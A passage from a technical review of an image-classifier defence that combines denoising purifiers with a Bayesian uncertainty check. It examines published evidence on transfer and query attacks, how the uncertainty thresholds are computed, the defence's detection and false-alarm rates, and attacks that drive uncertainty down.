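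MagNet is also weak against some attackers who are unaware of it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that MagNet is less effective against attacks that keep the total change across all pixels small instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Such attacks can alter a few pixels heavily. The loop's main tests all use a per-pixel budget, so they would not reveal this weakness.

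PixelDefend's published results were strong when the attacker ignored the purifier. Under their strongest attack, Song and colleagues raised accuracy from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in 2018 and used it to break PixelDefend almost completely. They had partial success against Defense-GAN.

Before Theagarajan and Bhanu assembled their ensemble, other researchers had broken at least two of its purifiers in tests where the attacker knew or could imitate the defence. This matters less under the loop's main assumption, that the attacker knows nothing about the purifiers. If that assumption fails, the ensemble can be strong only if combining the purifiers removes weaknesses that each has alone.

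### Do the purifiers fail together?

He, Wei and colleagues tested this hope on three combined defences in *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017). One of them combined three detectors that different researchers had designed independently. An attacker who took all the components into account could fool every combination with small changes to the input. These systems detected attacks instead of averaging cleaned images, so the result applies to the loop only by analogy. It does show that designing defences independently doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different inputs.

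The purifiers in the loop may also overlap in what they miss, because PixelDefend and ShieldNets are both built on PixelCNN and the same training pictures are available to every purifier. Song and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers partly because models trained on the same data have had little exposure to the same regions of possible images. If so, purifiers trained on the same data could share weaknesses too. The ablation gives no clear sign of this, however, as PixelDefend and ShieldNets were the worst pair on CIFAR-10 under IFGSM and the best under BIM.

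Deliberate variety among an ensemble's members can help. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, studied an ensemble of classifiers, each trained on images with a different level of JPEG compression. Even when the attacker had full access, the ensemble resisted targeted attacks (those that aim for a particular wrong class) better if its members' weights were less correlated. Training purifiers separately, as Theagarajan and Bhanu did, does not ensure variety. MagNet's penalty for similarity comes closer to doing so.

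The most direct evidence on purifiers comes from Wang and colleagues in July 2026. They prepared adversarial images against a single purifier, the lightweight diffusion model mentioned above, and sent the same images unchanged through eight others: two smoothing filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers. The budget was 4 levels out of 255, less than a third of the smallest budget in the loop's main tests.

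| Purifier in front of the classifier | Ordinary PGD, purifier ignored | Attack prepared on one diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Averaged over the eight purifiers, the classifier got 16% of images wrong under the ordinary attack and 79% under the prepared one. The attacks did not cause all of these errors, because the purifiers alone caused mistakes on between 2% and 13% of unaltered images. But those mistakes are far too few to explain the increase from 16% to 79%.

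Wang and colleagues also mapped the places in an image where each purifier's output still depended on small changes to the input. The maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive places, and attacks prepared on them transferred well to weaker ones. Attacks prepared on weaker purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. For example, images prepared on the mean filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. An attacker therefore needs to choose a strong purifier to prepare attacks on.

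This counts against the independence argument, though the test differed from the loop in important ways. It included none of the loop's four purifiers, and nobody averaged the outputs. The attacker also had the protected classifier itself, because Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to study the purifiers in isolation. The loop's attacker usually has only a substitute, which should make transfer harder. But a filter, a compression format and a diffusion model differ from one another at least as much as MagNet differs from PixelDefend. If one image can get past all of them, independently trained parameters are weak grounds for expecting the loop's purifiers to fail separately.

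### Drawing a purifier at random

Instead of averaging several purifiers, *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides each image into patches and sends each patch to a purifier drawn at random from a pool. This takes about as much compute as running one purifier, however large the pool, whereas averaging takes more with every purifier added.

Their defence targets query attacks, in which the attacker has no substitute model. The attacker sends an image to the real system, changes it slightly, sends it again and compares the answers. A deterministic purifier is a fixed part of the system under attack. The attacker never needs its gradient, and any difference between two answers must come from the change to the image.

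With a random purifier, the comparison becomes unreliable. Suppose a small change lowers the score of the correct class by 0.001, but two purifiers give scores that differ by 0.02 on the same picture. If the two queries happen to go through different purifiers, the difference between the purifiers swamps the effect of the change. Guo and colleagues write the attacker's estimate of the gradient as

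$$\frac{f(m_{k_1}(x + \mu u)) - f(m_{k_2}(x))}{\mu}\, u$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $\mu$ the size of the step, and $m_{k_1}$ and $m_{k_2}$ the purifiers that happened to process the two queries. Dividing by a small $\mu$ magnifies the difference between them.

Guo and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of queries, which grows with the square of the largest difference $\nu$ between two purifiers' outputs. The bound describes how many queries are enough for the attack to converge, so a larger value weakens the attacker's guarantee but doesn't prove that the attack must take longer. They cannot measure $\nu$ directly and assume that it rises with the number of purifiers. If the purifiers in a pool are very similar, adding more of them would barely change $\nu$.

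The experiments are more convincing. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. DISCO is an earlier purifier that Guo and colleagues ran in its deterministic form.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | No defence | DISCO | PuriDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Confidence scores | 200 | 26.6% | 21.0% | 77.3% |
| Square | Confidence scores | 2,500 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 67.8% |
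| Boundary | Top class only | 2,500 | 60.0% | 66.0% | 82.9% |
| HopSkipJump | Top class only | 2,500 | 72.6% | 81.7% | 84.8% |

Against the Square attack, the deterministic purifier gave almost no protection, and after 200 queries it did slightly worse than no defence. Random purifiers kept accuracy at 67.8% after 2,500 queries, but they lowered accuracy on clean images to 84.1%, from 94.8% for the undefended classifier.

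The loop's protected classifier, however, returns only the top class, so the last two rows are closer to its situation. In those rows, random purifiers beat the deterministic one by 17 points under the Boundary attack but by only 3 under HopSkipJump. An attacker who sees only the top class learns less from each query, so the defender has less need for randomness. An attacker could also repeat each query and average the answers, much as EOT does, but this would use up the query budget faster.

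Averaging the purifiers removes most of the randomness that would disturb a query attack, because in the loop MagNet and PixelDefend give the same output each time and ShieldNets contributes only a third of the averaged image. A defender most concerned about query attacks would have reason to draw purifiers at random instead, which would add randomness and also save computation.

The choice between averaging the purifiers and drawing one at random is less clear for transfer attacks, which make up most of the loop's tests. The attacker submits a finished image and does not need to compare answers. If the image fools only some of the purifiers, the result of a random draw depends on which one is picked, while averaging may dilute the adversarial change enough for the image to be classified correctly. If the image fools all of them, as many of the images that Wang and colleagues prepared did,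 neither method helps. They list this as a specific risk for defences that switch between purifiers at random.

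## How the uncertainty check is computed and where its thresholds lie

However the defender combines the purifiers, acceptance depends on the two uncertainty values from the Bayesian network. Their formulas are short but require a probability distribution over the network's weights, which nobody can compute exactly.

### Learning a distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. Many other settings of the weights would usually fit the training images about as well, and they may give different answers for an image unlike any of those. A Bayesian network keeps all the settings and gives each a probability. With $D$ for the training data and $w$ for a complete set of weights, Bayes' rule gives

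$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before training, and $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. The result, $p(w \mid D)$, is the posterior distribution. To predict the class $y$ of a new image $x$, the network would average the predictions from every possible set of weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

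$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) explains that exact Bayesian inference over a neural network's weights is intractable because there are too many weights and the network's formula doesn't allow exact integration. Brute force is also infeasible, since trying only ten values per weight in a network of 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations, and image classifiers commonly have millions of weights.

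Their method, Bayes by Backprop, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$. In the version that Theagarajan and Bhanu use, each weight has its own bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and is independent of the other weights. This doubles the number of values to learn. Training adjusts them to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The posterior itself is unknown, but the same values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also minimise a cost that does not contain it:

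$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right]$$

The first term penalises distributions that move far from the prior. The second rewards weights that predict the training labels well. $p(D)$ drops out because it does not depend on $q$.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a random number $\eta$ from a standard bell curve for every weight and sets $w = \mu + \sigma\eta$. A weight with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 becomes 0.28 if $\eta$ is −1.2, and 0.45 if the next draw is 0.5. The algorithm then runs the network with these weights, computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts every $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If the predictions get much worse when this weight moves away from 0.4, training narrows its bell curve. If they barely change, the first term of the loss pulls the curve towards the prior.

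Blundell and colleagues point out that both adjustments rescale and shift the gradient that ordinary training already computes, so the method takes fairly little extra computation. Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to convolutional networks, the type normally used for images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their Bayesian networks performed about as well as ordinary ones with the same architecture.

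The approximation loses information about how the weights depend on each other. For example, raising one weight while lowering another may leave the predictions unchanged. Independent bell curves cannot represent this correlation, which the true posterior would include. Minimising this form of the KL divergence also tends to make $q$ narrower than the posterior, which would make the network's predictions vary too little between weight samples.

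The uncertainty estimate can also be too high. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a poster from the University of Cambridge, compares several approximations and reports that Bayes by Backprop gave large aleatoric uncertainty on MNIST because it fitted the data poorly. It also describes the method's settings as difficult to tune. A poorly fitted Bayesian network would cause more false alarms in the purification loop, because its uncertainty would be high even on clean images.

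### Both uncertainties from three weight samples

For each check, the system draws $S$ sets of weights from $q$. Let $\hat g_i$ be the list of class probabilities that the network gives with set $i$, and $\tilde g$ the average of these lists. The two measures are

$$\text{Aleatoric} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[\mathrm{diag}(\hat g_i) - \hat g_i \hat g_i^{T}\right]$$

$$\text{Epistemic} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} (\hat g_i - \tilde g)(\hat g_i - \tilde g)^{T}$$

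Each formula produces a matrix with one row and one column per class, and the diagonal contains a variance for each class. With two classes, A and B, the diagonal entries are equal, so one number is enough. If $p_i$ is the probability of class A from weight sample $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, the aleatoric value is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the epistemic value is the average of $(p_i - \bar p)^2$.

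Suppose three weight samples give class A probabilities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. The aleatoric value is (0.1056 + 0.0900 + 0.0736) / 3 = 0.0897. The probabilities differ from their average of 0.90 by 0.02, 0 and 0.02, so the epistemic value is (0.0004 + 0 + 0.0004) / 3 = 0.0003.

Now suppose the three samples give 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. The aleatoric value is (0.0475 + 0.2500 + 0.0475) / 3 = 0.1150, and the epistemic value is (0.2025 + 0 + 0.2025) / 3 = 0.1350. The table adds a case in which all three samples give 0.50.

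| Probability of class A | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0897 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1150 | 0.1350 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 |

For a given average prediction $\bar p$, the two values always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and the split between them depends on how much the weight samples agree. The last two rows have the same average prediction, but only the middle row has any epistemic uncertainty.

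Neither formula contains the true class. If all three samples gave the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the aleatoric value would be 0.0099 and the epistemic value 0, and the image would pass. An attacker who targeted the Bayesian network would aim for this result.

Shridhar and colleagues took the formulas from earlier work and changed how the network turns its raw outputs into probabilities. The usual function, softmax, takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. They replaced the exponential with softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, which grows much more slowly. For two classes with raw outputs of 3 and 1, softmax gives the first class 88% and normalised softplus gives it 70%, which doubles the aleatoric value from 0.105 to 0.210. A network trained with softplus would learn different raw outputs, so the difference in practice may be smaller, but uncertainties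 from the two functions aren't directly comparable. Theagarajan and Bhanu cite Shridhar and colleagues for the two measures without saying which function they used.

They also don't explain how they reduce each table to the single number that they compare with a threshold. They may have used the diagonal entry for the predicted class or the sum of the diagonal, but they can't have used the average of the diagonal. With the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, that average could never exceed 0.005, and the lowest threshold for this dataset is 0.0598, so the check would never flag anything. If they used the entry for the predicted class, the aleatoric threshold of 0.0597 for CIFAR-10 would flag an image whenever the weight samples agreed on a top probability below about 94%. If they used the sum, the cutoff would be about 97%. Either cutoff would be strict enough to flag the first example above, in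 which all three samples favour class A at around 90%.

The epistemic value also depends on the number of weight samples, $S$. Because the formula divides by $S$ and not $S-1$, the value is on average a third too low with three samples and a tenth too low with ten. A defender therefore needs to use the same $S$ when setting the thresholds and when running the system. The values vary slightly between runs, so an image near a threshold might fail the first time and pass when resubmitted.

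Some of these papers confuse aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Shridhar and colleagues write that more data would reduce aleatoric uncertainty, while reducing epistemic uncertainty requires a better model. Theagarajan and Bhanu say that aleatoric uncertainty rises when some classes lack data, and they compare adversarial images to the rare classes of an unbalanced dataset. On the usual definition, a shortage of data causes epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves the weights poorly determined. Blundell and colleagues follow that definition when they describe uncertainty about the weights falling as more data arrive. The confusion does not affect the loop's decisions, since either value can flag an image, but it weakens the explanation of why adversarial images should have high aleatoric uncertainty.

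### Setting the thresholds

Theagarajan and Bhanu set the thresholds from attacked images. They attack the student model with IFGSM, BIM and PGD at ε = 1/255, a change of one level per pixel. They then pass the attacked images to the Bayesian network and calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each uncertainty, which gives the thresholds

$$T_1 = \mu_{\text{aleatoric}} - 3\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad T_2 = \mu_{\text{epistemic}} - 3\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}$$

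The system flags an image if either uncertainty exceeds its threshold. For example, if the attacked images had a mean aleatoric uncertainty of 0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.008, the threshold $T_1$ would be 0.060.

They chose such a small attack to find the lowest uncertainty an adversarial image is likely to have. They treat one standard deviation below the mean as the minimum for known attacks, and set each threshold two standard deviations lower to allow for attacks they have not seen. If the uncertainties followed a normal distribution, only 0.13% of attacked images would fall below each threshold. An image has to be below both to pass, so even fewer attacked images should go undetected.

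This rule does not use clean images, so it does not limit false alarms. If clean images had a mean aleatoric uncertainty of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.010, a threshold of 0.060 would flag about 7% of them. If their mean were 0.060 instead, the rule would set the same threshold and flag half of them.

The choice of ε = 1/255 makes this more likely to be a problem. An image that differs from the original by one level per pixel is nearly the same, so the Bayesian network may give both similar uncertainties. A threshold below the uncertainties of almost all attacked images could then be below those of most clean images too.

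A defender could instead set the thresholds from clean images, for instance so that the check flags 5% of them. This would control false alarms without requiring a guess about future attacks, but it would not limit missed attacks. Ideally, the defender would measure both kinds of error at many thresholds before choosing. Theagarajan and Bhanu report both errors only at the thresholds their rule produces.

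Those thresholds are specific to the Bayesian network that produced them. Four datasets have results for two levels of access to the teacher's training images, and on all four, both thresholds were lower when the defender had more of those images. On MIO-TCD, for example, adding half of the teacher's training images lowered $T_1$ from 0.0604 to 0.0580 and $T_2$ from 0.0689 to 0.0656. A defender who retrains the network therefore has to generate new attacks and set the thresholds again.

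### How well the check detects attacks

Theagarajan and Bhanu tested the check without the purifiers on a mix of adversarial and non-adversarial images. They made the adversarial images with IFGSM, one of the three attacks used to set the thresholds, at perturbation budgets of 0.05 and 0.2.

| Dataset | Correct, ε = 0.05 | False alarms | Misses | Correct, ε = 0.2 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
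| Fashion-MNIST | 93.51% | 3.95% | 2.54% | 98.34% | 1.13% | 0.53% |
| GTSRB | 91.06% | 6.36% | 2.58% | 97.61% | 1.38% | 1.01% |
| MIO-TCD | 87.74% | 9.77% | 2.49% | 97.03% | 2.16% | 0.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.34% | 15.26% | 5.40% | 95.47% | 3.65% | 0.88% |
| MS-Celeb | 72.93% | 20.15% | 6.92% | 93.45% | 4.91% | 1.64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 69.05% | 23.94% | 7.01% | 92.58% | 5.35% | 2.07% |

The three figures for each dataset and budget add up to exactly 100%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, for instance, 79.34 + 15.26 + 5.40 = 100. The false alarms (15.26% here) and misses must therefore be shares of all inputs. The check flags more than 15.26% of clean images, because clean images are only part of the total.

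How much larger depends on the mix of clean and adversarial inputs, which the 2021 paper doesn't give. If half the inputs were clean, the check flagged about 31% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.05 and missed 11% of adversarial ones. On Tiny-ImageNet at the same ε, it flagged about 48% of clean images and missed 14% of adversarial ones. The same assumption gives 8% false alarms and 5% misses on Fashion-MNIST, which is much more usable.

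The differences in the check's performance between datasets follow the accuracy of the defender's student model more closely than the complexity of the backgrounds. The student was right on about 90% of clean images from Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, 75% from MS-Celeb and 41% from Tiny-ImageNet. The Bayesian network learned from the same data, so it probably had similar trouble with the harder datasets and was therefore uncertain about many clean images. Theagarajan and Bhanu attribute the differences to backgrounds, since Fashion-MNIST shows one object on plain black and Tiny-ImageNet has more complex scenes. However, the check also did well on traffic signs and vehicles, which are real photographs too.

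Misses are far more common than the 0.13% a bell curve would suggest. The lowest figure at ε = 0.05 is 2.49% of all inputs, on MIO-TCD, which is about 19 times as high. The share of adversarial images that got through must be at least 2.49%, whatever the mix of clean and adversarial inputs. The tested attack was also 13 times as large as the one used to set the thresholds, which should have made detection easier, since Theagarajan and Bhanu report that uncertainty rises with the attack budget.

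Even if the uncertainties don't follow a bell curve, Cantelli's inequality allows at most 10% of them to be three standard deviations or more below the mean. If half the inputs were adversarial, the miss rates on CIFAR-10, MS-Celeb and Tiny-ImageNet all exceeded 10%, so the tested images must have had a different distribution of uncertainty from the images used to set the thresholds. Perhaps the larger change pushed some images so far into a wrong class that the Bayesian network's uncertainty became low again. The lower miss rates at ε = 0.2 are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out at ε = 0.05.

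The false alarms at the two budgets are harder to explain. The attacker's budget does not affect clean images, and the thresholds are supposed to be fixed, so the share of false alarms should be the same in both tests if the mix of images is the same. Instead, it falls at the larger budget on every dataset, by a factor of 3.5 to 4.6. On CIFAR-10, this drop accounts for 11.6 of the 16.1 percentage points by which accuracy rises, so most of the apparent improvement against stronger attacks comes from clean images.

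The second test may have included fewer clean images. Or Theagarajan and Bhanu may have counted failed attacks as non-adversarial, as they do in their next experiment. Fewer attacks fail at a larger budget, so fewer images could then cause a false alarm. But this can't fully explain the Tiny-ImageNet result. In the next experiment, the attack failed on only 1,276 of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images, or about 13%, whereas false alarms at ε = 0.05 made up 24% of all inputs.

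### When attacks are rare

Most systems receive far more ordinary images than attacks. Suppose 1% of the traffic is adversarial and the check has the CIFAR-10 error rates for ε = 0.05, still assuming that half the test images were clean. Out of 10,000 inputs, the first check would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Clean | 3,021 | 6,879 | 9,900 |

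Only 2.9% of the flagged images are adversarial. The assumption about the mix has little effect on this figure. At least 15.26% of clean images must have caused false alarms and at least 5.40% of adversarial ones must have been missed, so at most 5.9% of flagged images would be adversarial. With the error rates from the ε = 0.2 test and an even mix, the share would be 12%.

A flag is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an operator who treated every flag as an incident would spend nearly all their time on ordinary images. A pass is more informative, because 0.16% of the images that pass are adversarial, compared with 1% of all images.

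False alarms also add computation. With three purifiers and ten weight samples, if the check flagged 31% of clean images and one round of cleaning were enough for each flagged image, a clean image would take about 15 model evaluations on average instead of 11.

Theagarajan and Bhanu acknowledge that false alarms are much more common than misses and defend the imbalance by arguing that misclassifying an adversarial image does more damage than misclassifying a clean one. A false alarm also doesn't necessarily leave the user without an answer, because the system cleans a flagged image before it considers rejecting it. In their tests, one round of cleaning rarely changed the classifier's answer on images that had not fooled it.

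This reply works well for clean images that pass after a round or two, but less well for images that are hard to recognise for ordinary reasons. A purifier can't recover the detail missing from a blurred photograph, so the uncertainty may stay above the threshold until the system rejects the image. The detection results cover only the first check, so they don't show how often this happens.

Such rejections may also be more common for some classes than for others. If uncertainty is higher for classes with few training images, as Theagarajan and Bhanu say, the check will flag rare traffic signs more often than common ones, and people with few training photographs more often than people with many. The traffic-sign, vehicle and face datasets are all unbalanced in this way, but the detection results are reported only as an average for each dataset, not by class.

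## Whether Bayesian uncertainty survives attacks aimed at it

Like the purifiers, the uncertainty check relies on the idea that an adversarial change moves an image away from ordinary ones. The weight samples all fit the training images, but training doesn't force their predictions to match on an image unlike those, so epistemic uncertainty should rise.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that adversarial images should be unlike the training images. Moving a picture through the region of ordinary pictures can change what it shows, for example from one person's face to another's. An adversarial change alters the network's answer but not what a person sees, so they infer that it must push the picture out of that region.

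This argument can fail in two ways. First, the altered picture may end up just outside the region of ordinary pictures. Feinman and colleagues describe a hard-to-detect case in which the altered picture lands close to the ordinary pictures of the wrong class and far from the boundary between the classes. Second, the weight samples may agree on pictures that are nothing like the training data. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) trained a Bayesian network on handwritten digits and found that it was highly confident about some kinds of random noise.

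### Early evidence for detection

Feinman and colleagues estimated uncertainty using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Researchers normally use dropout only during training, but if it is left on afterwards, each run gives a slightly different prediction and serves as an approximate sample of the network's weights. They ran every image through the network 50 times and measured how much the predictions varied. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, then counted how often the attack raised the uncertainty.

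| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong answer | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W (changes few pixels) | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Most of the attacks raised uncertainty on most images. The exception was BIM when it kept going after the network had made a mistake. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the images it produced this way had higher uncertainty than the originals.

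Their final detector combined uncertainty with an estimate of how close an image's internal features were to those of training images from the predicted class. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image more suspicious than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

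The detector still had an AUC of 95.4% even against the longer BIM attack on CIFAR-10. The second measure probably accounts for this, because it moved in the expected direction on 98.8% of those images. The detector had also trained on examples of the attack, so it could learn to flag unusually low uncertainty. The purification loop has no second measure and flags only high uncertainty, so it would miss images with unusually low uncertainty.

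Rawat and colleagues tested four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including one trained with Bayes by Backprop, the method used in the loop. Uncertainty rose as the attack got stronger. It also rose when they created the adversarial images using a separate, ordinary network, which is closer to the transfer attacks in the loop's main tests. However, they used only FGSM, and they plotted the increase without giving detection rates. Random noise had much the same effect on uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty can be used to distinguish attacked images from noisy ones.

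Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared uncertainty measures on larger photographs of cats and dogs. They point out that every weight sample should give a similarly uncertain prediction for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Total uncertainty would flag this harmless image, but disagreement between the samples would not. They concluded that disagreement was the better signal of an attack. In the purification loop, either uncertainty value can flag an image, so the aleatoric threshold may cause false alarms on clean but ambiguous pictures.

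### How an attack on accuracy can lower uncertainty

The two versions of BIM gave such different results because uncertainty is highest near the boundary between classes. An attack that stops at the first wrong prediction leaves the image near that boundary, where the predictions from some weight samples have changed and those from others have not. If the attack continues, the remaining predictions change too.

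Here is an invented example with two classes and three weight samples.

| Stage of the attack | Probability of the correct class | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.0383 | 0.0001 |
| Near the boundary | 0.80, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.1658 | 0.0817 |
| Well past the boundary | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.0195 | 0.0001 |

By the end, all three samples are confidently wrong, and the aleatoric value is about half what it was for the clean image. To cause this, the attacker only had to lower the average probability of the correct class, because that average can approach zero only if the probability approaches zero in nearly all the samples.

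If the average prediction gives any single class a probability of 99%, the two uncertainty values cannot add up to more than 0.02, however the samples differ. This limit applies whether the system uses the diagonal entry for the predicted class or the sum of the diagonal. It also applies when there are more than two classes and the samples agree that the correct class is wrong but disagree about which other class is right. The loop's thresholds for faces were 0.0572 and 0.0620, so an image with such a confident prediction would pass easily. Smith and Gal make the same argument in terms of entropy. Samples cannot disagree much when their average prediction is confident, and attacks tend to produce confident predictions as a side effect.

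An attacker who targets the average prediction searches for an altered image on which the weight samples make the same mistake. The off-data argument assumes that the samples are free to disagree on that image.

### LiBRe, a Bayesian add-on for detection

Full Bayesian networks are slow to run, and by 2021 there was evidence that their uncertainty was unreliable on adversarial images. In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues tried to solve both problems by making only the last few layers of an existing network Bayesian. They replaced these layers with 20 copies and trained the copies further so that they differed. An image goes through the rest of the network once and then through all 20 copies. This took less than twice as long as running the ordinary network and was more than ten times as fast as either of the two fully Bayesian methods they timed.

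They also trained the copies to disagree on disturbed images, by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the model if two copies produced similar features for it. This required no adversarial examples, though they chose the noise strength to suit the attacks they planned to test. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 16 levels, and the noise limit varied between 8 and 32.

As a third change, they measured uncertainty by how much the copies' internal features varied, whereas earlier detectors had usually compared the final class probabilities. The table shows their AUC on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Mean-field inference, like Bayes by Backprop in the loop, gives each weight an independent bell curve.

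| Method | What the uncertainty compares | FGSM | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Class probabilities | 75.9% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Dropout | Features | 60.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean-field | Features | 10.2% | 78.0% | 99.2% |
| Mean-field, with noise training | Features | 98.6% | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| LiBRe | Class probabilities | 70.8% | 10.7% | 36.1% |
| LiBRe | Features | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.4% |

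An AUC of 4.9% means that the detector ranked a clean image as more suspicious than a PGD image about 95% of the time. The same effect appeared in the longer BIM attack. Measuring uncertainty from features avoids this effect because features can still differ after the class probabilities have all settled near 0 or 1. Deng and colleagues similarly say that turning features into class probabilities discards information needed to measure uncertainty. The loop computes both of its values from class probabilities, so the first and fifth rows are the most relevant to it.

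Noise training mattered almost as much as the choice of measure, raising the mean-field network's AUC against FGSM from 10.2% to 98.6%. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this training moves the network away from the true Bayesian posterior. LiBRe's success therefore depends a lot on training for the task and is not good evidence that Bayesian uncertainty detects attacks by itself.

LiBRe also did well against transfer attacks, scoring between 98.2% and 100% on images prepared with a larger ordinary network. In the same test, the mean-field network without noise training scored between 15.0% and 50.4% on the four attacks. This counts against the loop, whose Bayesian network uses the same type of distribution and mainly faces transfer attacks. But the comparison is imperfect, because uncertainty was measured from features and the mean-field network started from a trained ordinary network.

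A defender could apply LiBRe's method to the loop's own Bayesian network without access to the protected classifier. But the attacks in these tests targeted the model's predictions and were not designed to reduce the feature variance, so we can't infer from the near-perfect scores how the method would perform against an attacker who knew the variance was being measured.

### Attackers who target the uncertainty

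Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector, and broke all of them with an attack objective suited to each. Later papers disagree about how badly the dropout detector failed. Smith and Gal call it a partial exception to the general failure, whereas Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, count it as broken.

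A Bayesian network's uncertainty can change abruptly with small changes to the image, which makes its gradient hard to use. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by attacking a Gaussian process classifier. A Gaussian process keeps a distribution over the functions that could explain the training data, and its uncertainty changes smoothly. They showed that the classifier could give a wrong answer while its confidence and uncertainty both looked normal. They also found that, in most tasks, confidence and uncertainty depended on slightly different features of the input, so an attacker may need to adjust for both.

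Feng and colleagues ran the broadest test of Bayesian networks. They compared four ways of approximating the distribution over weights:

- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** draws weight samples that approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Researchers treat it as the gold standard, but it takes too much computation for large networks.
- **Bayes by Backprop** is the loop's method.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** is the method that Feinman and colleagues used.
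- **Function-space variational inference** is a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights.

The attacker knew the whole network and could draw weight samples from it. Feng and colleagues used FGSM, 40-step PGD, and a two-stage attack they call PGD+. PGD+ first searches for a perturbation that causes a wrong answer, then tries to lower the uncertainty within the same perturbation budget.

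Half the test images were clean and half were adversarial. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first, and Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on the images that remained. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, so the result does not depend on a single threshold. If the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial image wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

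| Dataset and budget | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| | Function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
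| | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| | Function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
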